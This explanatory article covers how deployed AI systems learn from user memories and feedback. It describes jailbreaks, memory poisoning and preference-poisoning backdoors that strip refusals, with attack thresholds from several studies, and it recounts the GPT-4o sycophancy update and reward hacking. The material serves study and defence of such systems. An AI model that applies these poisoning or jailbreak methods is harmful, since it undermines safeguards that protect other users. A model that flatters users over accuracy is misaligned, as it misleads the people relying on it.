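# Limits on what AI systems may learn from their users

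## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to learn from its users?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to produce text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the trained model keeps no copies of the sentences it has processed, only the adjusted weights. Further training instils safety behaviour, which is what a model does to avoid harm, such as refusing a dangerous request or warning of a risk. That behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities.

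Developers usually stop training a model before they release it. Millions of people then use the same fixed weights, and nothing they type changes them. Meanwhile, the developer collects data, trains and tests a successor, and replaces the old model with it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that freezing the weights is useful because the model that inspectors test is the model that people go on to use. Under continual learning, a model keeps learning after release, in frequent updates or without pause, so the model in use is no longer the one that was tested. In January 2026 the Initiative judged continual learning still some way off for the most advanced models, and in October *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still described deployed models as largely static.

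A system with frozen weights can still change with use, because it can store information outside its weights. An update is any lasting change to a deployed system that results from its use, whether to the weights or to a store of memories.

### Where a trace of use can stay

| Place | How long the trace lasts | Whom it reaches | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the conversation ends | The people in it | Yes |
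| Persistent memory | Until someone deletes it or the system revises it | Usually one account | In part |
| A per-user adaptation | Until the developer retrains or discards it | One person or organisation | No |
| The shared weights | Until later training overwrites it or the developer withdraws the version | Every user of the model | No |

Each time the model replies, it reads the conversation so far, so a correction near the start can affect an answer near the end. The correction does not carry over to a new conversation.

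Persistent memory is text or records that a system saves from one session and reads in later ones. The system adds the saved text to the model's input along with the new question, and the model's weights don't change. ChatGPT has two kinds. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats change over time, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks those details out of a user's history. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported a new version in June that also revises entries over time. In OpenAI's own tests, adherence to a user's preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report, so saved information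 now has more influence on later answers.

Users can inspect this store through a memory summary on the settings screen, but OpenAI warns that the summary may not include every detail that Memory can draw on. Deleting a chat does not remove saved memories. If a user switches memory off, the old chats remain, and switching it on again can produce new memories from them. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a news report from October 2026, advises anyone who wants a detail gone to delete the source chats and files as well.

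Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Besides facts about a person, they can write down and reuse skills, tool definitions and workflow rules, according to Chen and colleagues. If several agents read the same workflow rule, a lesson from one person's session can affect other people's sessions without any change to the model's weights.

A per-user adaptation changes the model's weights, but only for one person or organisation. The developer trains a private copy of the model, or a small add-on to it, on that customer's data. Opening the resulting file shows only numbers, not what was learned, but the developer can discard the whole adaptation and go back to the common model.

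Undoing a change to shared weights means withdrawing that version of the model for everybody. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has encoded in the weights. One person's saved memories can also help shape the weights that everyone shares. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that both chats and saved memories may be used for training if the user has left on the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

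### How a reaction becomes a lesson

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. In its simplest form, the developer supplies requests paired with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Snowflake sells such training, and its product page *Cortex Training* gives the example of a customer-service agent that learns a firm's escalation rules from successful past exchanges.

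In preference tuning, people rate responses or choose the better of two, so no one has to supply a ready-made answer. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do more of whatever raised its score, called the reward signal. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simple example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores 0. If the programmer will accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. A model trained on this score learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated, but even in this simple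 one, the score depends on whether the programmer accepted the suggestion and not on the reason.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that learns from ordinary replies, without needing ratings or clicks. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people use for tasks on their own computers. After it answers, the user might say thanks or ask again, or a program might return an error. A second model, the judge, reads the answer and what followed, then returns +1, −1 or 0. A user who has to ask again counts as dissatisfied. The system runs the judge several times and takes the majority result.

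Some replies also say what should have happened. Wang and colleagues give the example "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses such a reply into a short hint, and the system adds the hint to the original prompt. It then compares, at each position in the answer, how probable the likeliest next words are with the hint and without it. Training moves the model that lacks the hint toward the model that has it, and a cap on each gap keeps one odd correction from dragging the model too far. The score and the hint enter a single training objective with equal weight:

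L = L(score) + L(hint)

Every turn the judge assesses gets a score. Hints are rarer but carry more information because they apply to individual words. In the experiments with personal agents, a training step ran after every 16 samples.

To measure how fast this works, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users of a much smaller model. A student wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The opening message of a session never mentioned the preference, so a satisfactory first answer had to come from earlier learning. The researchers counted the sessions until the first answer was satisfactory in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 15.0 sessions when a separate model was trained for each user and 10.3 when one shared model was trained on all three. Two systems that store lessons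 outside the model's weights needed about 15 under either arrangement.

Real people are less consistent than simulated ones with a single fixed wish, so these counts are probably optimistic. The gap between 15.0 and 10.3 is still of interest. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning sped up because the three users' goals were linked, but in such a shared model, a lesson from one user can also change what another user gets. The judge counted meeting the student's wish to hide the use of AI as satisfaction, just as it counted meeting the teacher's wish for kind comments.

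### One turn of the loop

An update goes through six steps: interaction, signal, selection of data, training or memory write, test, and release. A user's influence varies greatly between steps.

Users have the most influence over the interaction. They write the prompts, decide how often to ask, and can press for a particular kind of answer, although the model still composes it. They have almost as much influence over the feedback signal. They alone decide whether to click thumbs up, and they write the replies from which a judge model may infer satisfaction.

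The developer decides which conversations to keep and how to filter them. OpenClaw-RL, for instance, trains on the agent's main answers and on tool results, but leaves out side traffic such as memory housekeeping. Users also have some say. They can opt out of training, and OpenAI keeps temporary chats out of both memory and training while they remain temporary. Users who have opted out can also, in effect, opt a conversation back in by rating a response. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* states that the entire conversation attached to the rating may then be used for training.

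The developer controls the code, the reward formula and the size of each adjustment in the training step, so users cannot change any of these directly. Users can directly add to a system's memory, however, as when a ChatGPT user asks it to remember something.

Before release, a careful developer tests the new weights without involving users. The four components that Wang and colleagues describe for OpenClaw-RL (serving the model, hosting its environment, judging and training) do not include such a test, and frequent updates make any test result outdated sooner. After release, people react to the new version, and their reactions feed the next round of training. A memory entry usually goes through fewer steps, because the system can read it as soon as the next conversation.

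Chen and colleagues put the same loop in symbols. An agent at step *t* is a bundle, *A*ₜ = (Θₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ), made up of its weights, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow. From the record of a task and the feedback on it, the system proposes a set of candidate changes. A selection rule picks one of them, δₜ, or picks none, and the agent becomes

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₜ, δₜ),

where *U* is the operation that commits the change. The selection rule has two inputs, an estimate of how useful the change looks and a check on whether it is allowed. Chen and colleagues insist on keeping these apart. A change that worked well in one task has some evidence of usefulness behind it, and that evidence gives no permission to apply the change everywhere.

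### Which products learned from use in late 2026

ChatGPT learned from its users at two speeds. Its memory could change from one conversation to the next, while its weights changed with releases. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Business customers' conversations are excluded unless they opt in. OpenAI gives no schedule for this training and does not link specific releases to specific batches of conversations. The releases came close together. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 for work and programming to November 17 and a version for everyday chat to November 23.

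Cursor updated its model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could ship new weights for Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours. That pace was unusual. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months. The March figure may no longer describe the product, because SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on November 30 (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

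Other firms sell tools for training models on usage data. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Trajectory, a start-up whose platform collects feedback from a customer's application and automatically retrains the customer's own copy of an openly available model. Snowflake lets customers capture their AI agents' logs and train on them. These tools adapt a model for each organisation separately, so a bad lesson in one need not spread beyond that customer's users. Other large developers set their own rules on user data, so OpenAI's rules are not a guide to theirs.

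### Jailbreaks, poisoning and the attacker

Suppose a woman asks a model how to get into someone else's email account, and it refuses. She then writes that she is a licensed security tester working with the owner's consent and adds some invented paperwork, and the model gives her the instructions. This is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules in one conversation without changing the model. If she or anyone else asks plainly in a new chat, the model still refuses.

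Now suppose she wants to remove the refusal itself. She tells the same story in many conversations, rating every compliant answer up and every refusal down. If the developer selects her conversations for training and the developer's tests don't catch the change, the next release may comply more readily when a stranger tells the story, or even when a stranger makes the request without it. This is called poisoning, which means planting data, ratings or memories so that a system learns what the attacker wants. She could also poison her own account's memory by saving a note that she is a licensed tester whose requests need no questions.

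The transcript of a successful jailbreak can end up in training data, even if the user only wanted an answer. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the same words can be harmless in a passing conversation, unsafe in persistent memory, and worse still once an agent has turned them into a rule for later work.

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here has one or more ordinary accounts. She controls her prompts, replies and ratings, sees the system's answers, and can compare a new release with the old one to check for changes. She cannot read or edit the weights, training code, reward formula, data filters or tests. This excludes dishonest employees and anyone with a stolen copy of the weights. It also excludes people who download an open model and fine-tune it, since they need no trickery and change nobody else's system.

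Even with a few hundred accounts, an attacker of this sort would supply only a tiny share of ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI put the service's weekly users at about 1.2 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Kosmo. How much the attacker can achieve depends on how many bad examples it takes to teach a model something, and on whether hers look different from the rest.

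## How can a hostile user change a model through its training?

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to write like a young American and learn from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours Tay had begun posting racist messages and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft had switched it off, according to the BBC's *Tay*. By then the account had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

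Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for the company's chatbot Tay and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He did not explain in the apology what the vulnerability was. The Next Web (2016) reported that Microsoft had given Tay various filters and tested it on a small group of users before release.

Tay may not have learned much of its worst output from users. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users obtained some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while other replies were "organic". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay went from parroting users to generating racially charged conversations of its own. Neither report gives the number of tweets of each kind. Repeating a sentence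 on command does not change the system, just as a jailbreak does not. Tay would have shown learning only if it later produced something similar for a person who had not asked for it, and even that might have come from its original training data. The reports on Tay are therefore poor evidence of how much users can teach a chatbot.

### Teaching a falsehood with ratings alone

Users of current assistants have less control than Tay's users had, because preference tuning reinforces answers the model wrote, and users can only rate them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why developers have treated such ratings as low-risk. One person's bad votes should be outweighed by everyone else's, and past research suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style rather than its knowledge.

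The attack by Hillel and colleagues relies on the fact that a language model picks each word partly by chance, so even an unlikely answer will appear now and then. If a user approves the unwanted answer whenever it appears and disapproves of the alternatives, training makes that answer more likely. To make the unwanted answer appear more often, they wrote prompts that left the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one. In the stronger version of the attack, they also put the question whose answer they wanted to corrupt into the prompt, so that the effect would carry over when somebody else asked that question on its own.

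In a simplified case, an attacker has the most effect when the model is evenly split between a true and a false answer. Suppose the model has only these two possible answers and gives the false one with probability *p*. The user can approve the false answer only when it appears, which happens a fraction *p* of the time. Each approval has an effect proportional to 1 − *p*, which is how far *p* can still rise. The average effect per conversation is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%.

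The prompts worked roughly as intended. The false statement appeared in 43% of GPT-5's answers and, among the small models, in 47% of Qwen 2.5-7B's and 68% of Zephyr-7B's. Nobody retrained GPT-5, so its figure shows only that a large commercial model will also give the false statement in some answers and not others.

For the main experiment the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples. A simulated attacker supplied 10% of them and a public collection of ordinary ratings supplied the rest. The attacker wanted the model to believe in an animal called a wag, which does not exist. Training used a method called KTO, which needs only a thumbs up or down on single answers. It tracks how far the probability of each answer has moved:

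r = log( P(new) / P(reference) )

P(new) is the probability that the model under training assigns to the answer. P(reference) is the probability that the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before training, assigns to the same answer. When training starts, the two are equal and r is zero. A thumbs up raises r for that answer, and a thumbs down lowers it.

The researchers tested the model before and after the attack by asking it to choose between a statement that treated the wag as real and one that did not. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the target question. When an attacker could write the false answers directly into the training data, instead of prompting the model to produce them, the figure was 97%. Hillel and colleagues repeated the ratings-only attack with false financial news,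 such as a sudden fall in the stock market, and with insecure code that switched off a program's check that it had reached the genuine server.

| False lesson | What the attacker controlled | Choosing between given answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | The training data | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51% or 65% | No effect at usual volumes |
| Financial news | Prompts and ratings | 80.7% | No effect at usual volumes |
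| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

The attack was much weaker in the last column, where the model was simply asked what a wag is. This test is closer to normal use than making the model choose between two statements. The model went back to what it had known before, even in runs with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. False answers did appear in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, but only in 16% of replies. An attacker who could write the training data reached 93% with only a few hundred examples, so being limited to ratings made an attacker much less effective.

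By contrast, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of free answers after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to overwrite its knowledge with a new fact. If they are right, it may also be easier to wear down a model's refusals than to teach it about wags, because a model that refuses a dangerous request can often answer it, as jailbreaks show. The experiment did not test refusals.

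Some of the paper's figures are hard to compare because it reports starting points inconsistently. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test before training is 63.2% in the experiment with the invented animal, but "approximately 70%" in the one with insecure code. In the financial news experiment, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any attack, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models guessing at ambiguous questions. Their discussion of the code experiment gives no starting rate, and it describes the test as a choice between two answers, whereas the appendix describes three. If there were two, 53% is close to chance, and the 60% from free answers is stronger evidence.

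The attack was also much weaker under another training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap in r between the chosen answer and the rejected one. With the same prompts and the same share of poisoned data, the false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of free answers, compared with 51% and 65% under KTO. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, but the DPO results look more like a small effect that survives the change of method.

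*LLM Hypnosis* claims in its abstract, in the revised version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026, that a single ordinary user can cause lasting changes across a whole system. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since it trained small open models on simulated records of an attack. Commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine, as Hillel and colleagues acknowledge, and may filter out hostile accounts before training begins. The experiment does show that a user can change what a model does for other people without writing any of the training answers.

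### Can poisoned feedback remove refusals?

Earlier research on this question mostly considered a dishonest rater paid by the developer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would choose. The developer then trains the language model on many prompts, using the reward model to score its answers. A dishonest comparison therefore affects the language model only indirectly, by corrupting the scores.

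In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested how much hostile feedback affects a model trained on it. Their attacker wrote harmful requests, added a secret word to each, and marked the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker aimed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. Anyone who knew the word could then add it to any request and get a harmful answer, while everyone else would find the model as safe as before.

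Only 212 dishonest comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, were enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at ranking safe answers above harmful ones fell from 75% to 44%. Without the word, it stayed accurate even when 10% of the comparisons were dishonest, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem.

Getting the language model itself to misbehave took about ten times as many dishonest comparisons, roughly 5% of the total, or some 2,100 in this data set. Rando and Tramèr attribute the gap to the practice stage, when the language model writes new answers that the attacker neither chooses nor labels. The attacker needed fewer dishonest comparisons if the developer trained on the data more times, or if the attack targeted a single topic such as murder.

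Later work found RLHF harder to poison than earlier work had suggested, and DPO easier. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of poisoned data through several stages of training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their trigger was an everyday sentence asking for an honest answer, which someone unaware of the trigger might type by accident. They first used ready-made answers to train each model to refuse harmful requests, then applied either RLHF or DPO.

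Sanderson and colleagues found that corrupting the reward model alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the comparisons reversed. This seems to conflict with the earlier study by Rando and Tramèr, who for simplicity had also left the poisoned examples in the first round of fine-tuning, but who state that the attack works without them. Sanderson and colleagues got a strong effect only when they poisoned both the fine-tuning and the reward model, and then only on their larger models. The two teams used different models, so the disagreement remains unresolved, but 5% now looks like an optimistic estimate of the share of comparisons an attacker would need to reverse if they could change only the ratings.

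DPO has no reward model that could weaken the attack, so each reversed pair directly raises the language model's probability of giving the harmful answer relative to the refusal. Reversing 2% of the pairs made the 1.7-billion-weight model answer every harmful test request that contained the trigger, and reversing 1.5% made it answer 92.8% of them. *SAFER* (2025) cites a lower threshold from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who planted a harmful backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data. These thresholds depend on the model, the trigger and the definition of success, so none of them can be treated as a safe limit.

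A user who can choose between two answers has the access needed for the DPO attack. She writes a harmful request containing the trigger and picks the answer that complies. If a product offers only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the closest equivalent is the KTO attack that Hillel and colleagues ran.

Poisoning the first stage requires more of the attacker, who has to get complete harmful answers into the fine-tuning data. Sanderson and colleagues replaced 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%), and the model then complied with more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference tuning afterwards brought the rate close to zero, but a little more poison in the second stage brought the backdoor back. With 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, compliance reached 100%. Checking each stage separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

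In another test, two attackers used different triggers at different stages of training without knowing about each other. In the DPO version, each trigger made the model's answers more harmful, but the one planted during preference tuning had a much larger effect. This matters for any service that trains repeatedly on its users' data, since several groups may attack it over the years without coordinating.

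A developer can prevent this attack by taking human preferences out of the score. Sanderson and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed rule, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, so raters can't influence the score. Such rules exist for mathematics and some programming, but not for deciding whether a reply was kind or a refusal was reasonable. OpenClaw-RL and Cursor both learn from users' reactions, which this remedy would remove from the score.

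A trigger can also be a topic rather than a code word or set phrase. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger was the subject of AI. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, two models expressed negative views of AI more often when the subject came up, even though users had not asked for an opinion. Both models learned to favour the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs. Their scores on a general test of helpfulness and harmlessness still rose, so a developer relying on that test would have had a reason to release them. Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested 22 models in *PoisonBench* (2024) and found that the effect of poisoning can spread to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

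All of these attacks assume that hostile ratings reach the training data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preferences in image generators, states that the attacker's access to paid raters is an assumption and "not a verifiable fact". Access to a public chatbot's rating buttons doesn't have to be assumed, because anyone can open an account, but outsiders don't know which of those ratings the developer uses.

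### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

The risk to a service the size of ChatGPT depends largely on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If she must supply 2% of all ratings, a few hundred accounts are far too few among a billion users. But if a few hundred bad examples are enough for a data set of any size, the service's growth does not protect it.

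In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a vast collection of text. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models received more text, as is usual, with amounts ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

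The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean training text. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger, and ended in gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings, and varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models.

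The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a bigger data set gives attackers more places to plant their documents while the number they need stays about the same.

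They found the same pattern in an experiment on refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful requests containing a trigger with compliant answers. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, behaved the same way.

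Ratings seem to follow a similar rule, though the evidence from Hillel and colleagues is limited. In their multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. With 10,000 clean examples in the mixture, 100 for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and does not counteract them.

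Fu and colleagues appear to contradict this, since they found that the effect of an attack grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share. But the findings may be compatible, because doubling the share in a data set of fixed size also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in such an experiment. Souly and colleagues similarly criticize earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning and preference data, including PoisonBench. They say that none of these studies examined the effect of varying the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that many reported only the share.

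### Why 250 documents may not mean 250 ratings

The figure of 250 can't be applied directly to thumbs up, because a pretraining attacker writes her documents in full, gibberish included, while a user has to get the model to produce the unwanted answer before she can approve it. The experiment with the invented animal shows how much effort that takes. If the developer uses a reward model, the user's approval also has to change the reward model before it can affect the trained model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preferences influence the trained model less directly than numerical rewards do, which makes the result of an attack harder to predict.

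The trigger probably matters even more. A rare string of characters hardly ever occurs in clean text, so no amount of clean text teaches the model what should follow it. The same holds for the wag, an animal that other users never mention. Removing a refusal for everybody is different. Requests for help with breaking into an email account are common, and other people's ratings and the developer's own safety examples will often favour refusing them. More of these ratings and examples should counteract the poisoned data more strongly, so the share of poisoned data may well matter for this kind of change.

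None of the experiments described here settles this question, because the ones on refusals all used a trigger and the one on ratings alone did not measure refusals. An attacker might get round the problem by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, like the story told by the woman in the previous section who claims to be a licensed security tester. Few honest users tell that story, so the model would get little clean feedback against answering people who do. Her attack would not remove the refusal for everyone, but anyone who told a similar story could get past it.

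The effect of time also differs between the two settings. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that follows in practice. The suppressed backdoors of Sanderson and colleagues suggest that many might become inactive without disappearing.

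Neither team modelled an attacker who responds to repeated updates on a service that learns continually. Other users' clean ratings may weaken a bad lesson between updates, but the attacker can test each new release, see how much of the lesson remains, and submit more ratings to reinforce it. Whether the lesson grows stronger or weaker over many rounds would depend on how fast it fades compared with how fast she can rate, and these experiments measured neither rate on a live service.

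## How can ordinary feedback weaken safety without an attacker?

Users who mean no harm can still approve harmful answers, because a rating reflects what a person thinks of an answer moments after reading it. A user may discover only weeks later that the advice was bad, but her thumbs-up still counts in training. The answer may also hurt a small group of people whose ratings hardly affect the total, or somebody who was never in the conversation.

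A flaw in the score can also lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward in a way the designers did not want. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the score, because training strengthens any behaviour that scored well, for whatever reason.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of accuracy or good judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regards this as a safety concern because so many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

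OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

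Adding a new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has changed. In an invented example, a frank answer to someone with a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer totals 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds one third. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

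Most of OpenAI's tests gave no warning. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI counts thumbs-up ratings in these tests, so the results partly measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win.

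Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

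OpenAI maintains that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI had noticed the danger before release but trusted its usage figures more, which were strong because people in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

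Restoring the old version did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

It is unclear how much of this the thumbs signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update had also launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's account says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and describes no experiment in which the company retrained the model without the new signal.

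### Did OpenAI change its process?

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose between several personalities.

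OpenAI kept some of these promises within months. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI released an update that October, which it reports reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The company also added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and let users choose among personalities.

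These are OpenAI's measurements of its own product, and a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on similar scores. But there is some outside support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

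The promise to block a popular but worrying model is harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn about a release that never happened. The commercial pressure behind the April decision also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

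### Why users reward agreement and punish refusals

Flattery spreads through training when agreeable answers earn more reward than others, even slightly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on a covariance, a measure of whether agreement and reward tend to rise together in the model's answers before training. If each answer either agrees with the user's mistaken belief or doesn't, then for a small amount of training the result comes down to

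change in agreement ≈ β · *p*(1 − *p*) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing).

Here *p* is the share of answers that agreed before training, and β is how strongly training pursues the reward. If 20% of answers agreed, the gap in reward is 0.5 and β is 1, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also appeared in the simplified ratings attack described earlier, where an attacker created the gap in reward on purpose. Ordinary raters create it because they enjoy being agreed with.

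Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop it rising, while keeping the model as close as possible to what training would otherwise have produced. To apply the penalty, a developer has to be able to recognise when an answer endorses the user's belief. The penalty would not affect other behaviours that users reward.

Ordinary feedback can teach a model to comply with requests it ought to refuse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta using a reward model that predicted whether people would add a heart emoji to a message from the company's chatbot. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal even when it is right. If a man asks how to hurt his neighbour and the chatbot declines, he has no reason to send a heart, and the neighbour whom the refusal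 protects is not part of the conversation and can't give feedback.

The researchers tried to remove such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped. They kept most of the data unchanged and relied on a second reward model, trained to penalise unsafe answers, to counteract the effect. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and gave each at least a million prompts from real users.

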